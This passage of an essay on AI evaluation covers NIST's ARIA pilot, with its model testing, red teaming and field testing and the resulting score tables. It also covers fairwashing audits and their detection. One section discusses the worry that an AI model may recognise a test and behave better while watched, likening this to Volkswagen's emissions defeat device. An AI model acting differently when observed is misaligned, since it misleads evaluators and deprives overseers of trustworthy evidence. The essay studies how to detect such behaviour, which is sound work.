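The proposal by Weidinger and colleagues suits fairness researchers and auditors better than frontier evaluators. A developer can compare a bias test with thousands of real decisions, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics against which to check a test for pandemic risk. Evaluators of rare disasters would have to rely on near misses and laboratory trials. Weidinger and colleagues also offered no experiment to show that their approach predicts harm better than existing tests.

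### ARIA's three tests

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) has tried to combine several kinds of evidence. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. In model testing, staff use prepared prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday task, which NIST says can show how often it helped or harmed someone and who was affected.

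Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. These attempted three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious ones:

- Discussing a television series without giving away the plot stood in for protecting private or dangerous information.
- Planning meals to suit a person's diet stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
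- Giving accurate travel advice stood in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

Trained annotators judged the conversations, and the human testers answered questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. Its report gives these examples:

| | Travel application | Television application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
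| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each shows a different application and task. The overall score in each column equals the highest of the three test scores, and a different kind of test produced the highest score in each column. A developer that used only prepared prompts would have thought the travel application had almost no risk.

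Users and annotators also disagreed about risk. After field tests of the meal application, users' answers gave a risk score of 2.03, while annotators' labels gave 3.56. For the television application, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 against the annotators' 3.58. Asking only users or only experts would have given a different result.

These differences are weaker evidence than they look. Model testing used only three prompts for television, five for travel and eight for meals, and NIST was still working out how to express the uncertainty in the scores. The three levels also used partly different questions. The agency decided which questions measured which quality only after the testing, whereas a social scientist would want to decide that beforehand. The stand-ins may also be poor substitutes, because an application that respects everybody's allergies might still treat people differently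 by race.

ARIA shows that one team can run all three kinds of test on the same application, but it does not show that the combined score predicts harm. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that NIST did not intend ARIA to certify products. Some of ARIA's evidence came from a two-day red-teaming exercise that NIST ran with Humane Intelligence in October 2024, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make leading systems misbehave. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the results remained unpublished, reportedly for political reasons.

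### Systems that behave differently when watched

Frontier evaluators worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Car regulators faced the same problem in 2015, when they discovered that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would never have revealed the excess emissions, which researchers at West Virginia University had found by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the software, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests even if its developer didn't intend it to.

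Auditors knew about this danger independently of frontier evaluators. Since 2019 researchers have used the word "fairwashing" for making an unfair system look fair, for instance by giving auditors better answers than users get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proposes a remedy much like the road test. The auditor compares what a company's audit interface returns with what ordinary users receive.

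Suppose a hiring tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.50. To show auditors a ratio of 0.80, the company only has to report 120 of the 800 rejected women as selected. An auditor who sees only the company's report will calculate 320/400, or 0.80, and cannot detect the change. But if she can learn what happened to 20 randomly chosen rejected women, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one who was reported as selected, since each has a 15% chance of being one of the 120 and 1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96.

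Real comparisons are less exact. An auditor may have to guess applicants' gender from their first names, so even an honest company will produce some mismatches. The auditor then has to test whether there are more than wrong guesses would explain. In a simulation where such guesses were right 94.2% of the time, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues caught the manipulation in 70% of cases with 127 comparisons. They also proved that the check fails if the company supplies the accuracy figures for the guesses, because the company could overstate how many mismatches to expect.

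Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two such comparisons on deployed systems. One found significant differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public site during the 2024 European elections, and the other found inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. Such differences may come from a faulty data interface rather than deceit, but an auditor who relied on the official data alone would still have been misled.

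Without a second source, an auditor can only choose her questions well. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the company's answers must at least be consistent with one another. The auditor then looks for a set of questions for which any model giving the same answers would have nearly the same fairness score. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, this work showed that some kinds of model are harder to audit than others, and that choosing better questions cannot make up for this. The faked-answer experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests the same.

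Frontier evaluators have begun to adopt the auditors' practice of checking that the model tested is the one the company deployed. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to confirm this with statistical signatures. The check would catch a company that substitutes a safer model for the audit, but not a model that recognises the audit and changes its own behaviour, since the tested and deployed copies would be identical. To detect that, evaluators would also need records of ordinary use.

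Auditors have been slower to take up systematic elicitation. ARIA comes closest, since its red teamers reported how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded and how much effort they needed. Readers can therefore distinguish a rule that was broken on the second attempt from one that took a hundred. An auditor can use this method to disprove a claim that a product never gives dangerous advice, but the results would be a misleading guide to how often customers receive such advice, because few customers try that hard to get it.
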